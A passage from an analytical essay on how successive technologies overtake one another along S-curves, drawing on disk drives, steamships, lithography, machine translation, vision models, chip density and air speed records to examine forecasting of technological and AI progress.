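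Few of the scientists were journal editors or grant committee members when they died, so most had not been using such posts to block newcomers directly. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active. Fewer outsiders entered fields that were especially close-knit or where the leader's collaborators controlled funding or publication.

An 8 percent increase in papers is far short of a new paradigm, and the results may not apply outside biomedical research. They do show that who leads a field can affect when new work appears, even when neither the old approach nor the available science has changed. In hazard terms, the number of researchers willing to try an alternative depends partly on social factors, so a young paradigm with powerful leaders may be less likely to be challenged than an exhausted one without them.

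### When a successor causes the slowdown

The hardest problem for the exhaustion hypothesis is that a successor can cause the old technology's slowdown instead of resulting from it. Once a promising successor appears, money and researchers move to it, and the old technology improves more slowly. Anyone who later plots performance against time will see the old curve flatten around the time the new one begins, and may conclude that exhaustion brought on the successor.

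The plateaus Christensen found in disk-drive components came from such a withdrawal of effort. The 1939 speed record for piston-engined aircraft may also have lasted so long because air forces and manufacturers had little reason to build faster ones once they had jets.

The problem arises even in Olsson's model, where exhaustion does cause the switch. In the worked example, knowledge was still growing by about 3 units a year just before the switch, then stopped growing because the researchers had left. An economist with only the performance record would attribute the whole decline to exhaustion.

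Plotting performance against research effort, as Foster proposed, removes much of the distortion, but not all of it, because the best engineers may leave first and lower the average output of those who stay. The order of events is another check. If output per researcher fell before serious work on the successor began, that work can hardly have caused the first decline, though the expectation of a successor might have. Work on the turbojet began while the old technology was still improving quickly, so any later slowdown cannot have prompted it.

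A forecaster who ignores whether the successor arrived before the slowdown can count the same event twice. If a successor has already arrived and slowed progress in the old paradigm, she may mistake the slowdown for exhaustion and raise her estimate of the chance that a successor will appear.

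## How an inferior newcomer overtakes an established technology

A successor usually has to survive for years while performing worse than the technology it will replace. When the transistor appeared, factories, test equipment and circuit designs had all developed around the vacuum tube. A newcomer also tends to look bad because people judge it by the measure that mattered most for the old technology, and that is the measure engineers have worked hardest to improve.

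Someone has to pay for the newcomer while it is still inferior. Some early buyers value a different attribute, as hearing-aid makers did when they accepted expensive transistors to save on batteries. Patrons pay because they expect rapid improvement. The aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel hired Hans von Ohain in 1936 and funded three years of work on the turbojet before one powered an aircraft. Patrons can also fund a technology that fails to overtake the established one, as IBM did with X-ray lithography.

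### Smaller disk drives

Clayton Christensen based his theory of disruption on the history of computer disk drives. IBM's first drive, in 1956, was the size of a large refrigerator and stored 5 megabytes on fifty 24-inch disks. By the mid-1970s mainframe computers used 14-inch disks, and over the next fifteen years manufacturers introduced 8-inch, 5.25-inch, 3.5-inch and 2.5-inch drives. Each had a new architecture, meaning a different arrangement of largely familiar components.

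The makers of the first 8-inch drives, between 1978 and 1980, offered 10 to 40 megabytes when mainframe manufacturers wanted 300 or more. They sold their drives to makers of minicomputers instead. In 1980 Seagate introduced a 5.25-inch drive with 5 megabytes, which the Computer History Museum's *1980* describes as a product for the growing market in desktop personal computers. Minicomputer makers had little use for it. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen compared typical drives of the two sizes in 1981:

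| | 8-inch | 5.25-inch |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, megabytes | 60 | 10 |
| Access time, milliseconds | 30 | 160 |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight, pounds | 21 | 6 |
| Volume, cubic inches | 566 | 150 |

The smaller drive was worse on every measure minicomputer makers cared about, including cost per megabyte. But a desktop computer had no room for the larger drive, and few desktop owners could have afforded one. By 1986 Seagate had grown into a $700 million company, according to Hardenbergh's *DTACK Revisited*.

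Capacity then rose faster than customers' needs. Christensen reported that makers of 8-inch drives increased capacity by more than 40 percent a year. At that rate, capacity grows from 40 megabytes to 300 in about six years. By the mid-1980s, 8-inch drives had moved into mainframes. Two-thirds of the companies that made 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch model.

Christensen defined disruptive technologies as innovations that bring "worse product performance, at least in the near term" (quoted in Harvard Magazine, 2014). Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) explain in *Disruptive Innovation* that a well-run company might ignore such a technology because its best customers do not want the product and the early market is small and offers low margins. A newcomer with no customers has less to lose. Some newcomers begin with the least demanding buyers in an existing market, as small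 steel mills did. Others sell to people who would otherwise have bought nothing, as Sony did with its pocket transistor radio.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II*, Christensen argued that the usual drawing of intersecting S-curves misrepresents a change of architecture. The drawing has only one vertical axis, but buyers in the early market for the 5.25-inch disk drive cared more about size and price than capacity. A graph of capacity would have shown that the drive was inferior, but not why people bought it.

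Christensen's disk-drive history is persuasive about how inferior products survive, but less persuasive about what happens to established companies. He used Seagate, which was slow to sell 3.5-inch drives, as an example of a leader overtaken by newcomers. Yet in 1996 Seagate bought Conner Peripherals, the company that had done most to establish the 3.5-inch drive, and it still makes drives. Newcomers were also at risk. Of 138 firms known to have entered the industry by 1990, 103 had failed.

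Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's wider theory in 2015 by asking 79 experts about 77 examples from his books. They checked whether established companies were improving their products, whether those improvements exceeded what customers needed, whether the companies could have responded, and whether they declined because of the disruption. Only seven examples met all four conditions. This is a serious problem for the theory, which Christensen based partly on these examples, although whether a company could have responded is a matter of judgement. The result is much weaker evidence against the claim that successors start out worse, which was not one of the four conditions.

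### When the curves cross

The logistic curve shows how quickly an inferior newcomer can overtake. The old technology in this example has a ceiling of 100, a growth rate of 0.5 per year and a midpoint in year 10. Its newcomer goes on sale in year 10 and has a ceiling of 400 and a midpoint in year 25. By the time the two are close, the old technology has almost reached its ceiling, so the crossover comes roughly when

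K_new / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))) = K_old

Here K_new and K_old are the two ceilings, and r and t0 are the newcomer's growth rate and midpoint. Solving for t gives

t = t0 − ln(K_new/K_old − 1) / r

With a growth rate of 0.5, the newcomer overtakes at year 25 − ln(3)/0.5, or about 22.8. With a growth rate of 0.2 and the same midpoint, it overtakes near year 19.5.

| Year | Old technology | Newcomer, r = 0.5 | Newcomer, r = 0.2 |
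|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 19 |
| 15 | 92 | 2.7 | 48 |
| 20 | 99 | 30 | 108 |
| 23 | 100 | 108 | 161 |
| 25 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

In year 20 the faster newcomer performs less than a third as well as the old technology. Within three years it is ahead, and by year 25 it is twice as good. A manager who compares only current performance will have little warning.

The slower newcomer overtakes first because both newcomers have the same midpoint, so the slower one must already be far ahead of the faster one in year 10. If it had also started from 0.2, it would not have overtaken until about year 42.

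If engineers raise the old technology's ceiling by half, to 150, the faster newcomer overtakes it near year 24 and the slower one near year 22.4. The delay is ln(1.8)/r, which is 1.2 years for the faster newcomer and 2.9 for the slower one. The same improvement therefore delays a slower rival longer. If the old ceiling rose above 400, neither newcomer would ever overtake it.

Customers can switch before the crossover. A customer who needs a performance of only 50 could switch to the faster newcomer in year 21.1, or to the slower one in year 15.3. This is the arithmetic behind Christensen's argument about products that exceed customers' needs, and it matters most when the newcomer improves slowly.

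### Steam on the short routes

Steamships and sailing ships competed for most of the nineteenth century, and steam overtook sail at a different time on each route. In 1971, the economic historian C. Knick Harley explained this pattern by the cost of fuel. A steamship had to carry its coal, which took up space that could have held paying cargo.

For example, a steamship with room for 1,000 tons of coal and cargo might burn 100 tons of coal per 1,000 miles. It can carry 700 tons of cargo on a voyage of 3,000 miles, but only 200 on one of 8,000 miles. An engine that burns half as much coal increases the cargo on the short voyage by about a fifth, to 850 tons, and triples it on the long one, to 600. Better engines thus let steam compete on progressively longer routes. Stopping for coal on the way helped less than it might have, because much of the coal at distant ports had been shipped from Britain.

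Steamships took over short European routes first, then the North Atlantic. The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and shortened the voyage to India for steamships, while sailing ships generally still had to go round Africa. Sailing ships were still carrying grain from California and Australia to Europe in the 1880s. A shipowner's choice depended on how far the cargo had to go, so steam overtook sail at different times on different routes.

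Sailing ships also gave their name to the "sailing ship effect", the idea that an old technology improves faster when a new one threatens it. W. H. Ward claimed in 1967 that sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after the steamship's introduction than in the three centuries before. If the effect is common, forecasters who extend the old technology's previous trend will expect the crossover too early.

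When an established technology improves after a rival appears, the rival did not necessarily cause the improvement. Companies always have reasons to improve their products, including competition from others that use the same technology. John Howells re-examined the evidence in 2002, including the case of sailing ships, and concluded that such an effect was rare if it existed at all. In 2013, Sandro Mendonça found that sailing ships were already being modernized before steam became a serious competitor. The earlier period matters because the claim is that a rival changes the rate of improvement.

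Averages can also make an established technology appear to improve in response to a threat. If half the sailing ships in a fleet travel at 6 knots and half at 10, their average speed is 8. When steamships replace the slower half, the average rises to 10, although nobody has built a better sailing ship. Some real improvements came from technology that sailing ships shared with steamships, such as iron hulls, which shipbuilders might have adopted without any threat.

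Utterback and Kim's cases of gaslight and household iceboxes are better evidence that competition can revive an old technology, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that it will.

### Bottlenecks around the newcomer

A new technology can be ready before the parts and materials it depends on. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied this in a 2016 paper on optical lithography and its rivals in chip-making, which covered ten changes of technology between 1972 and 2009. A new lithography machine is of little use until suppliers also have a suitable light source, lens, mask and resist. Improvements in the same parts and materials may meanwhile help the old technology, as when better lenses and resists took optical lithography past its predicted limits.

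Adner and Kapoor found that these two conditions helped explain how quickly one generation of machines replaced another. Replacement was fastest when the newcomer faced few bottlenecks and the old technology had little room for improvement, and slowest when the reverse was true on both counts. In terms of the crossover formula, a bottleneck postpones the newcomer's midpoint, while an extension of the old technology raises K_old. If a bottleneck lasts five years, the faster newcomer in the earlier example overtakes in these years:

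| | Old ceiling stays at 100 | Old ceiling rises to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 22.8 | 24.0 |
| Five-year bottleneck | 27.8 | 29.0 |

An old technology can look equally secure in both columns of the lower row. In the left-hand column, though, it survives only because the newcomer still lacks something it needs, and the old technology's position can collapse soon after the missing part becomes available. Adner and Kapoor called this an "illusion of resilience".

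Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength, was delayed in both ways. Engineers struggled for years to make a light source that was powerful enough. Meanwhile, chip makers extended the existing method by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and by printing a single layer in several steps. Mass production with extreme ultraviolet light began only around 2019, decades after research started.

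Ten changes in one industry are a small sample, and it is easier to identify a bottleneck in hindsight than to predict when it will end. But the idea lets forecasters look beyond the newcomer's own performance and ask which missing component is holding the newcomer back and who is working on that component.

### How often newcomers overtake

In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) followed all 36 platform technologies that had reached the market in seven fields, including lighting, data transfer and painkillers. Their work on S-curves covered only 14. They counted a newcomer as overtaking the leading technology when its best product did better on the field's main measure, such as the light a lamp gives per watt.

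Seventeen of the 36 technologies started out worse than the technology then in the lead. That is about 59 percent of the 29 newcomers, since the first technology in each of the seven fields had no predecessor to compare it with. Only six of the 17, about a third, went on to overtake the leader. Some of the others may still do so, since several were young when the data ended.

People who study famous successions tend to see only the six newcomers that overtook the leading technology and miss the other eleven. A poor start followed by rapid improvement is therefore much less promising than the history of the transistor suggests. The evidence is even weaker for Christensen's claim that inferior newcomers are typically cheaper, since 88 percent of the 17 cost more than the leading technology when they entered the market. Nearly every newcomer did introduce some new advantage, as Christensen predicts.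 Liquid-crystal displays were more compact than cathode ray tubes, and plasma made larger screens practical.

Overtaken technologies sometimes regained the lead. Sood and Tellis found four cases of repeated crossings, two in computer memory and two in lighting. Gas-discharge lamps, which pass a current through gas at low pressure, lost their lead in efficiency to arc-discharge lamps, which use gas at high pressure. Gas-discharge lamps then stagnated for almost twenty years, while arc-discharge lamps improved every few years, before improving sharply and regaining the lead. This is hard to reconcile with two smooth logistic curves that cross once, but easy to explain if technologies improve in irregular steps, as Sood and Tellis had found in 2005.

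A technical lead did not always bring sales. Incandescent bulbs remained the best-selling lamps for decades after other lamps produced more light per watt. On average, a company using a new technology became the market leader about ten years after that technology took the lead in performance.

Sood and Tellis also tried to predict which newcomers would overtake established technologies. They left out each technology in turn, fitted a hazard model to the rest and used it to forecast the outcome for the one left out. Using only information available when a technology entered the market, the model correctly identified 75 percent of those that overtook and 63 percent of those that did not. These results are encouraging for a difficult problem, but the technologies left out shared their markets with others still in the data, which made the test easier than predicting what will happen in a new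 field.

### Translation with more data

Most histories plot rival technologies against time, but some AI methods overtake one another as training data grows. Machine translation is a well-measured example. Phrase-based systems learn from existing translations how to translate short sequences of words, then combine the translated phrases into sentences. Neural systems use a single network trained to convert a sentence into its translation.

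Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds on between 0.4 million and 386 million English words paired with Spanish translations. They also tested a phrase-based system with a language model trained on 2 billion words, which helped it choose fluent phrases. The scores below use BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches one by a human:

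| English words with translations | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with large language model | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 million | 22.2 | 26.9 | 18.2 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 193 million | 27.8 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system overtook the ordinary phrase-based one at about 15 million words, but it needed more than 96 million to overtake the one with the larger language model. Improving the old technology postponed the crossover, as in the logistic example, though here the delay is measured in data instead of years. In 2017 the better choice depended on how much translated text a developer had.

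The result also depended on the kind of text. When Koehn and Knowles trained German–English systems on medical documents and tested them on legal ones, the phrase-based system scored 10.2 and the neural system 3.9. The neural output was often fluent but unrelated to the original, which could easily mislead a reader.

Two years later, *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich and Zhang, 2019) found that neural systems could overtake phrase-based ones with less training data than earlier work had suggested. Sennrich and Zhang suspected that earlier researchers had trained neural systems on small datasets with settings suited to large ones, and they tested this on German–English translations of TED talks. With the usual settings and the full dataset of 3.2 million words, the neural system scored 25.7 and the phrase-based system 26.6. They then adapted the neural system to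 small datasets, for instance by giving it a smaller vocabulary and randomly hiding more words during training, which raised its score on the full dataset to 32.8. With only 100,000 words, the adapted system still narrowly beat the phrase-based one, by 16.6 to 15.9.

The two crossover points are not directly comparable, because the languages and texts differed from those in the 2017 experiment and the phrase-based system had no additional language model. Still, the comparison within the German–English experiment clearly shows that much of the neural system's apparent need for data came from researchers' inexperience in using it. Foster's account of the flat early part of an S-curve would predict this. A measured crossover can therefore be out of date soon after publication.

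### A crossover in vision that later disappeared

For most of the 2010s, the best image-recognition systems were convolutional networks. These apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so their design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied a transformer, a kind of network developed for language, by cutting each picture into patches and treating them like words in a sentence. The transformer has to learn from examples most of what a convolutional network assumes from the start.

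"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared vision transformers with convolutional networks by training both on random subsets of a collection of about 300 million images. A vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network requiring similar computation when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more. On the full collection, vision transformers needed between a quarter and a half as much computation as convolutional networks to reach the same performance. The convolutional network's built-in assumptions helped make up for scarce data, and became less useful as data grew plentiful.

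The transformer looked like a successor with a higher performance limit, and researchers increasingly adopted it. But the comparison used convolutional networks of an older design. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernized that design and reported that the updated network performed as well as or better than similarly sized transformers, even after training on a large dataset.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) went further in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, giving an unchanged convolutional design from 2021 a training budget similar to those of the best transformers. They trained it on about 4 billion images. Their largest model correctly classified 90.3 percent of images in ImageNet, a standard test, after about 110,000 hours of processor time. They estimated that a transformer with the same score would have needed 130,000 hours on the same hardware. That hardware suited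 the convolutional network better, so the small difference is weak evidence of which design is more efficient. But the similar results suggest that much of the earlier gap arose because transformers were compared with weak convolutional networks and training budgets were unequal.

Unlike the supposed sailing ship effect, this result required no late improvement to the old technology. Researchers had stopped devoting as much computation to it, just as IBM stopped developing ferrite heads for disk drives. Smith and colleagues still saw a practical advantage in transformers, since developers can use similar components for images and other kinds of data. A newcomer with an advantage like that can replace an established technology without ever clearly beating it on the main measure.

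## What a succession of S-curves adds up to

The best performance available can keep growing at a steady percentage rate for decades, even if each leading technology eventually levels off. A long exponential trend is therefore no evidence against S-curves. Whether the trend continues depends on when the next curve begins and how high it reaches, and a chart of past performance shows neither.

### Steady growth from curves that level off

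Suppose each successor has a ceiling m times as high as the last one's, and its midpoint comes g years later. Add all the curves together. Over g years, each curve reaches the stage its predecessor had reached, at m times the height, so the total is m times as large. The long-run growth rate is therefore

growth rate = ln(m) / g

If m is 10 and the gap is 9 years, performance doubles every 2.7 years on average. With a gap of 12 years, it doubles every 3.6 years.

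The steepness of the individual curves, r, does not appear in the formula, provided each curve climbs faster than the long-run trend, but it does affect how smooth the total looks. With m at 10, a gap of 9 years and r at 0.5, the doubling time varies only between about 2.4 and 3.1 years, so the total would look almost straight on a logarithmic scale. With r at 1, the doubling time varies between about 1.3 and 11 years, and the total would look like a staircase.

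Growth stays steady only if successors arrive at regular intervals or make larger jumps as the gaps lengthen. If each technology has raised the ceiling tenfold after 9 years and the gap doubles to 18, the next one has to raise it a hundredfold to keep the old pace. If the gaps lengthen from 9 years to 18 and then 27 while every jump stays tenfold, growth slows even though no successor has failed, and the average doubling time rises from 2.7 years to 5.4 and then 8.1.

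It is also hard to tell from a smooth trend how many S-curves it contains. Doubling every 2.7 years could come from a twofold jump every 2.7 years, a tenfold jump every 9, or a hundredfold jump every 18. The risks differ greatly, because one missing successor can hold performance near the old ceiling for almost two decades if the jumps are hundredfold, but for less than three years if they are twofold.

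### Multiplying curves instead of adding them

The Wharton model of AI capability multiplies a base curve by a reasoning curve. Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about the product of any number, k, of such curves:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The inflection points are α apart, and α is at least 2.

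Well before the first inflection, every factor grows almost exponentially at a rate of 1. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the product grows at a rate close to k. For x up to 0, the theorem places f between one-fifth of this exponential and the whole of it:

e^(kx) · e^(−αk(k + 1)/2)

Between the first and last inflections, the factors level off one after another. The approximation for this phase is

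f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives a growth rate of k − x/α, which falls steadily. After the last inflection, at x = kα, f stays between one-quarter and 1, so it can grow by at most a factor of four.

Ge and colleagues write that progress continues exponentially until the final inflection, though they add that the base of the exponent shrinks along the way. The qualification matters more than the word "exponentially", because growth at a constant percentage ends around the first inflection. The exact growth rate is the sum of the shares of their ceilings that the factors have still to gain:

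growth rate = (1 − σ(x − α)) + … + (1 − σ(x − kα))

For three technologies spaced 4 units apart, this rate is about 3.0 at x = 0, then 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 at the three inflections, and 0.02 four units after the last inflection. On a logarithmic chart, the line would bend long before the plateau.

Successive technologies can sustain percentage growth more easily when their gains multiply than when they add. Suppose performance starts at 10 and three innovations each add 90 points. Performance rises to 100, 190 and then 280, so the gains shrink from 900 percent to 90 and then 47. If each innovation instead multiplies performance by ten, it rises to 100, 1,000 and then 10,000, a gain of 900 percent each time. When gains add, each new S-curve therefore needs a higher ceiling than the last to keep percentage growth from falling.

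The theorem also assumes that all k technologies are already improving at the start, including those that will matter only much later. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to data is more realistic in this respect. Its reasoning factor is 1 plus a logistic term, so an AI model without reasoning keeps its base capability. If a new factor of this kind arrives every g years and climbs from 1 to m, the long-run growth rate is again ln(m)/g.

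The eventual plateau therefore follows from fixing the number of technologies in advance. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes this, and they read METR's exponential forecast as an implicit prediction that breakthroughs will continue. They also say that the multiplicative assumption still needs considerable validation. They support it by arguing that reasoning training needs a strong base model and substantially increases what that model can do. This makes some interaction plausible, but it doesn't establish that the two contributions multiply exactly.

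Multiplication is easier to justify for the resources that go into AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, the product would fall to 4.5-fold a year and the doubling time would lengthen from about 3.4 months to 5.5. This is the slowdown in the theorem's middle phase, but it applies to an input, and these figures don't show how capability responds to that input.

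Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many small changes that accumulate, and only partly to breakthroughs such as the transformer. If they are right, that part of the trend is closer to frequent small jumps than to rare hundredfold ones. It therefore depends less on any single successor arriving on time.

### Six waves in the density of chips

Microchips are one case where we can look for separate S-curves within an exponential trend. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles about every two years. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) instead studied density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. Chip area had also been doubling every 8.3 years, so transistor counts reflect both miniaturization and larger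 chips.

They took the densest product of each year from 1959 to 2013, using early circuits from Fairchild Semiconductor and later processors from Intel. They first fitted an exponential with one change of rate, which gave doubling times of 17 months up to the early 1970s and 33 months afterwards. Every observation since 1999 lay above the fitted line. The errors were also correlated from year to year, a sign that the formula did not capture some structure in the data.

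Burg and Ausubel then looked for S-curves with an algorithm that searched for a sharp rise in the growth rate followed by at least four years of flattening. They also used changes in acceleration to help locate each wave. A second program started from these estimates, generated many random sets of parameters, kept those that fitted best and repeated the process. To compare models, they used the corrected Akaike information criterion, which favors a close fit but penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the exponential scored −26, a pair of logistic curves −40 and a series of six waves −46.

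The six waves have midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. The waves lasted 7 to 11 years, with an average of 9.

These figures can be used to check the growth formula. Five successions occurred in 42 years, or one every 8.4 years on average. The ceilings rose from about 18 transistors per square millimetre to about 10 million, or roughly 14-fold per succession. (The published table gives a higher final ceiling, but its confidence interval supports 10 million.) With these values, the formula predicts a doubling every 2.2 years (about 26 months), which lies between the 17 and 33 months of the exponential fit.

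Growth in chip area accounts for much of the remaining difference from Moore's law. A tenfold rise in density every 9 years is about 26 percent a year in logarithmic terms, and growth in area adds about 8 points. The total of 34 percent matches the average annual growth in transistors per chip that *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives for Intel's logic chips, which went from 2,300 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000.

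The six waves are probably not six paradigms. Burg and Ausubel link the first to the planar transistor, the second to the metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor, the third to silicon gates and, tentatively, the sixth to printing with deep-ultraviolet lasers. The field-effect transistor controls current by a different principle from earlier transistors, but silicon gates changed the material of one part of that device, and the lasers are tools for making it. By Sood and Tellis's definitions, the silicon gates and the lasers look more like improvements within a platform than new platforms.

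The waves are not single process generations either, because chip makers have usually expected a new manufacturing process to about double density, and a tenfold wave would contain three or more such generations. "Regime" is a better word if the changes in growth were real, but some of the pauses may only reflect when products were released, and the same may be true of some of Sood and Tellis's steps.

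The search procedure was also biased towards finding pauses, because it counted a wave as finished only after several flat years. Six logistic curves have 18 parameters in total, which is a lot to fit to about 50 annual observations. The better score is reasonable evidence that growth was uneven, but weak evidence that it came in exactly six waves.

Burg and Ausubel then fitted another logistic curve through the six inflection points and projected one or perhaps two more waves before density saturates. They call this a speculative leap. The projection again has the problem of estimating a ceiling from early data, and the six points it uses were themselves fitted rather than measured.

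### Kurzweil's single exponential

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil counted five paradigms of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that a single exponential trend runs through all five and that its growth rate is itself rising. He estimated that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

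Nordhaus's price and performance data are a better test because he measured what machines could do, not just what they contained. The choice of measure can greatly change the answer. Nordhaus reports that early studies of computer prices found annual declines of 15 to 30 percent, while more recent ones found 25 to 45 percent. A chart that joined an older series to a newer one without adjusting for quality could create a break or hide one.

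Nordhaus's results support part of Kurzweil's claim. He estimates that computing has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the standard used. This improvement spanned several technologies, with no visible break in the trend when transistor computers arrived.

The period before the Second World War fits much less well. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier draft, put the improvement over the century before the war at perhaps tenfold, or a doubling about every 30 years. Kurzweil's doubling rate for 1910 to 1950 is ten times as high. The postwar trend therefore cannot be a continuation of steady exponential growth from the age of mechanical calculators.

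A wave of improvement in one component may not show up in the performance of the whole machine. The third density wave rose most between about 1976 and 1984, almost exactly the decade in which Nordhaus found the slowest postwar decline in the cost of computation. Memory, software and the price of the rest of the computer also affect that cost, so it can fall more slowly even while density increases.

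### More researchers for each doubling

A performance trend can continue because each researcher remains as productive as before, or because the number of researchers keeps rising. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, separated the two by writing growth as a product:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a scientist. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers, and it still has 1,000 if both figures quadruple. The measure treats spending on equipment as if it went to scientists' wages.

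Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by the same factor, or about 7 percent a year over roughly four decades. The industry kept Moore's law going by adding researchers.

They found the same direction of change for crop yields, medical research, individual firms and the American economy as a whole. Clancy reports that others have confirmed the result for firms in China and Germany. The studies he reviews contain few exceptions to the finding that constant percentage growth needs ever more research.

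This finding depends on measuring progress in percentages. American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year between 1980 and 2008, starting from roughly 100, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. The yearly gain in bushels did not change, but the annual growth rate fell from 1.5 percent to about 1 percent. The contrast is greater for chips, because one doubling added 2,300 transistors to the chip of 1971 but would have added 42 million to the chip of 2000. The absolute gain per researcher therefore grew enormously while the percentage gain per researcher shrank.

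Falling productivity over the long run is compatible with a reset at the start of each wave. Suppose three waves each raise density tenfold in six years and then stall for three, and each needs twice as many researchers as the one before:

| Wave | Researchers | Growth per researcher, climbing years | Growth per researcher, flat years | Average over the wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3.8 | 0 | 2.6 |
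| Second | 20 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Third | 40 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The figures are logarithmic percentages per year. Productivity recovers from zero to 1.9 between the end of the first wave and the start of the second, but halves when whole waves are compared. The example is close to what the chip data imply, since an 18-fold rise in effort spread over the four successions from 1972 to 2008 would be about a doubling each time.

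Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel objected in 2021 that progress consists mainly of creating new kinds of technology, so measuring returns within existing lines is like studying horse breeding and missing the car. If each line gets harder to improve but people keep opening new ones, research as a whole could remain as productive as ever.

Medical research gives the best answer, because a count of years of life saved includes gains from any technology, including antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy. Bloom and colleagues still found that each increase took more research, whether they measured effort by clinical trials or by scientific articles. The measure has a weakness, because a trial today may represent less effort than one in 1970. The remaining diseases may also be harder to treat because earlier research dealt with the easier ones, but that would explain the result rather than refute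 it, since it is one way for ideas to become harder to find.

New kinds of product should also affect firms' sales and market values, as well as total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. These measures show the same pattern, but they are less reliable evidence of it. A firm's sales can rise because its market grew, and Clancy cites Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of America's recent productivity slowdown to spending on services and to workers moving less often.

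The objection is stronger for chips. Clancy notes that the engineer and investor Henry Kressel accepts that doubling density has become harder but points to progress on other attributes, such as energy efficiency. If some of the 18-fold increase in researchers went to work on those attributes, density alone understates what the extra effort achieved. The broader results make it unlikely that this explains the whole decline, but we can't determine from them how much it does explain.

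### An average over several regimes

Forecasters often describe the returns to research with one parameter, such as the percentage by which performance rises when cumulative effort rises by 1 percent. If they estimate it across several regimes, the result is an average that may not hold within any of them.

Suppose cumulative effort grows by 7 percent a year, while density again rises tenfold in six years and stalls for three. Each 1 percent of extra effort brings about 5.5 percent of extra density during the climb and none during the pause. The average over the nine years is about 3.7 percent, which does not match any single year. A forecaster who used this average at the start of the pause would predict that density would slightly more than double in three years, but it would not grow at all. At the start of the next climb, the same forecaster would predict less than a fivefold rise in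 six years, but density would rise tenfold.

The average growth rate is useful over a complete cycle, as long as the next cycle resembles the last, but much less useful when the data contain a single large break. Nordhaus's draft gives a compound growth rate of 30 to 35 percent a year for computing over the twentieth century, which is far too high for the decades before the Second World War and too low for those after it. Adding more years from both periods would make the estimate look more precise without making it a better guide to growth in either.

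The 7 percent annual fall in chip research productivity is also an average of this kind. If the density waves were real, productivity repeatedly dropped almost to zero and recovered rather than declining steadily.

If errors stay on the same side of a fitted line for years, as they did for chips after 1999, one parameter may be covering several regimes. Fitting each regime separately reduces this error but leaves less data for each. Six waves over 55 years, for example, leave about nine annual observations per wave. The current regime matters most for a forecast, but it usually has fewer observations because it isn't over.

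## How long technological paradigms have lasted

Estimates of how long a technological paradigm lasts range from under ten years to well over a century. Much of the variation comes from people choosing different events to mark the beginning and end.

### Engines in the speed record

Official air speed records are unusually good evidence of how long each type of aircraft engine led, because an international federation checks each record and the engine of every record-holder is known. Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first in 1906, at 26 miles an hour. Piston engines held the record for 39 years, until November 1945, when a British Gloster Meteor jet flew at 606 miles an hour. Jets have held it for the 81 years since.

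A different rule would give different lengths. The last piston record, 469 miles an hour, dates from April 1939, and nobody ratified new records during the war, so jets overtook piston aircraft earlier than the official record shows. A German rocket plane secretly reached 624 miles an hour in 1941, and rocket planes have been the fastest aircraft for almost all the time since, so jets would hardly have led at all if the official record included rockets.

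*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the same record as an example of successive technologies and names ramjets as the last of them. But the current record, 2,193 miles an hour, belongs to the Lockheed SR-71, which flew on turbojets. A ramjet has no compressor and cannot get an aircraft off the ground. At high speed, the SR-71's engines sent some air around most of the compressor and into the afterburner, which may explain the label. The one record-holder with a separate ramjet, the French Griffon, held its record for 26 days in October 1959. Jets therefore went from 606 to 2,193 miles an hour without another kind of engine replacing them.

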